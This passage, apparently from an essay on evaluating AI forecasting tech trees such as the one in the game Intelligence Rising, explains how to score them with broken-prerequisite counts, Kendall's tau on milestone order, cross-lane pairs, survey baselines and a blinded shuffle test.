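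A **broken prerequisite** is a link in which the later node arrived first. Judges can test a link only once the later node has arrived. In the earlier example, a tree with formal proof search as the only prerequisite for gold-medal mathematics would have had a broken link by July 2025. An OR link breaks only if the later node arrives before all of the alternative prerequisites. Two lanes of four levels each have six links, so one break would mean that at least a sixth of them were wrong.

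**Order** compares the dates of every pair of nodes. Suppose a designer expects five milestones in the order A, B, C, D, E, and they actually arrive as A, C, B, D, E. Five milestones make ten pairs. Nine of them are in the expected order, and only B and C are reversed. The score is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total:

(9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8

Statisticians call this Kendall's tau. A perfect order scores 1, a completely reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0. Five of the 120 possible orders of five milestones score at least 0.8, so a designer guessing at random would score that high about 4% of the time.

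One badly misplaced milestone lowers the score much more than a swap between neighbours. Suppose the five milestones from the 2016 survey arrive in the expected order, except that the laundry robot comes last instead of before essays, the Putnam and publishable theorems. Three of the ten pairs would be in the wrong order, for a score of 0.4. About a quarter of random orders would do at least as well, so five milestones are too few to distinguish moderate skill from luck.

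Pairs of nodes within a lane also make a tree look more accurate than it is. If each level is simply a stronger version of the one before, the levels will almost certainly arrive in order, so predicting that order takes little insight. Two lanes of four levels have 28 pairs, 12 of them within a lane. The other 16 are a better test because the designer has to decide, for example, whether the third level of language comes before the second level of reinforcement learning. The nodes' dates show this order even when the tree has no link between them.

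Judges would also need a baseline for the scores. They could ask AI researchers to estimate dates for the same nodes, or ask the designers what order they would have guessed without a tree. If the tree did no better than a quick survey, its links would have added nothing to the forecast, though they might still be useful in play.

Intelligence Rising's designers could run a version of this test now. They have a tree from 2020, and they may be able to show when they wrote each card, because they used Google Slides for the online game and it keeps earlier versions of a file. The judges would already know what had happened, which could make them too generous or too harsh about vague nodes. To reduce this problem, the designers could give some judges the real tree and others a copy with the nodes shuffled, without telling them which they had. If the judges found both versions equally reasonable,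 the original order would deserve little credit.
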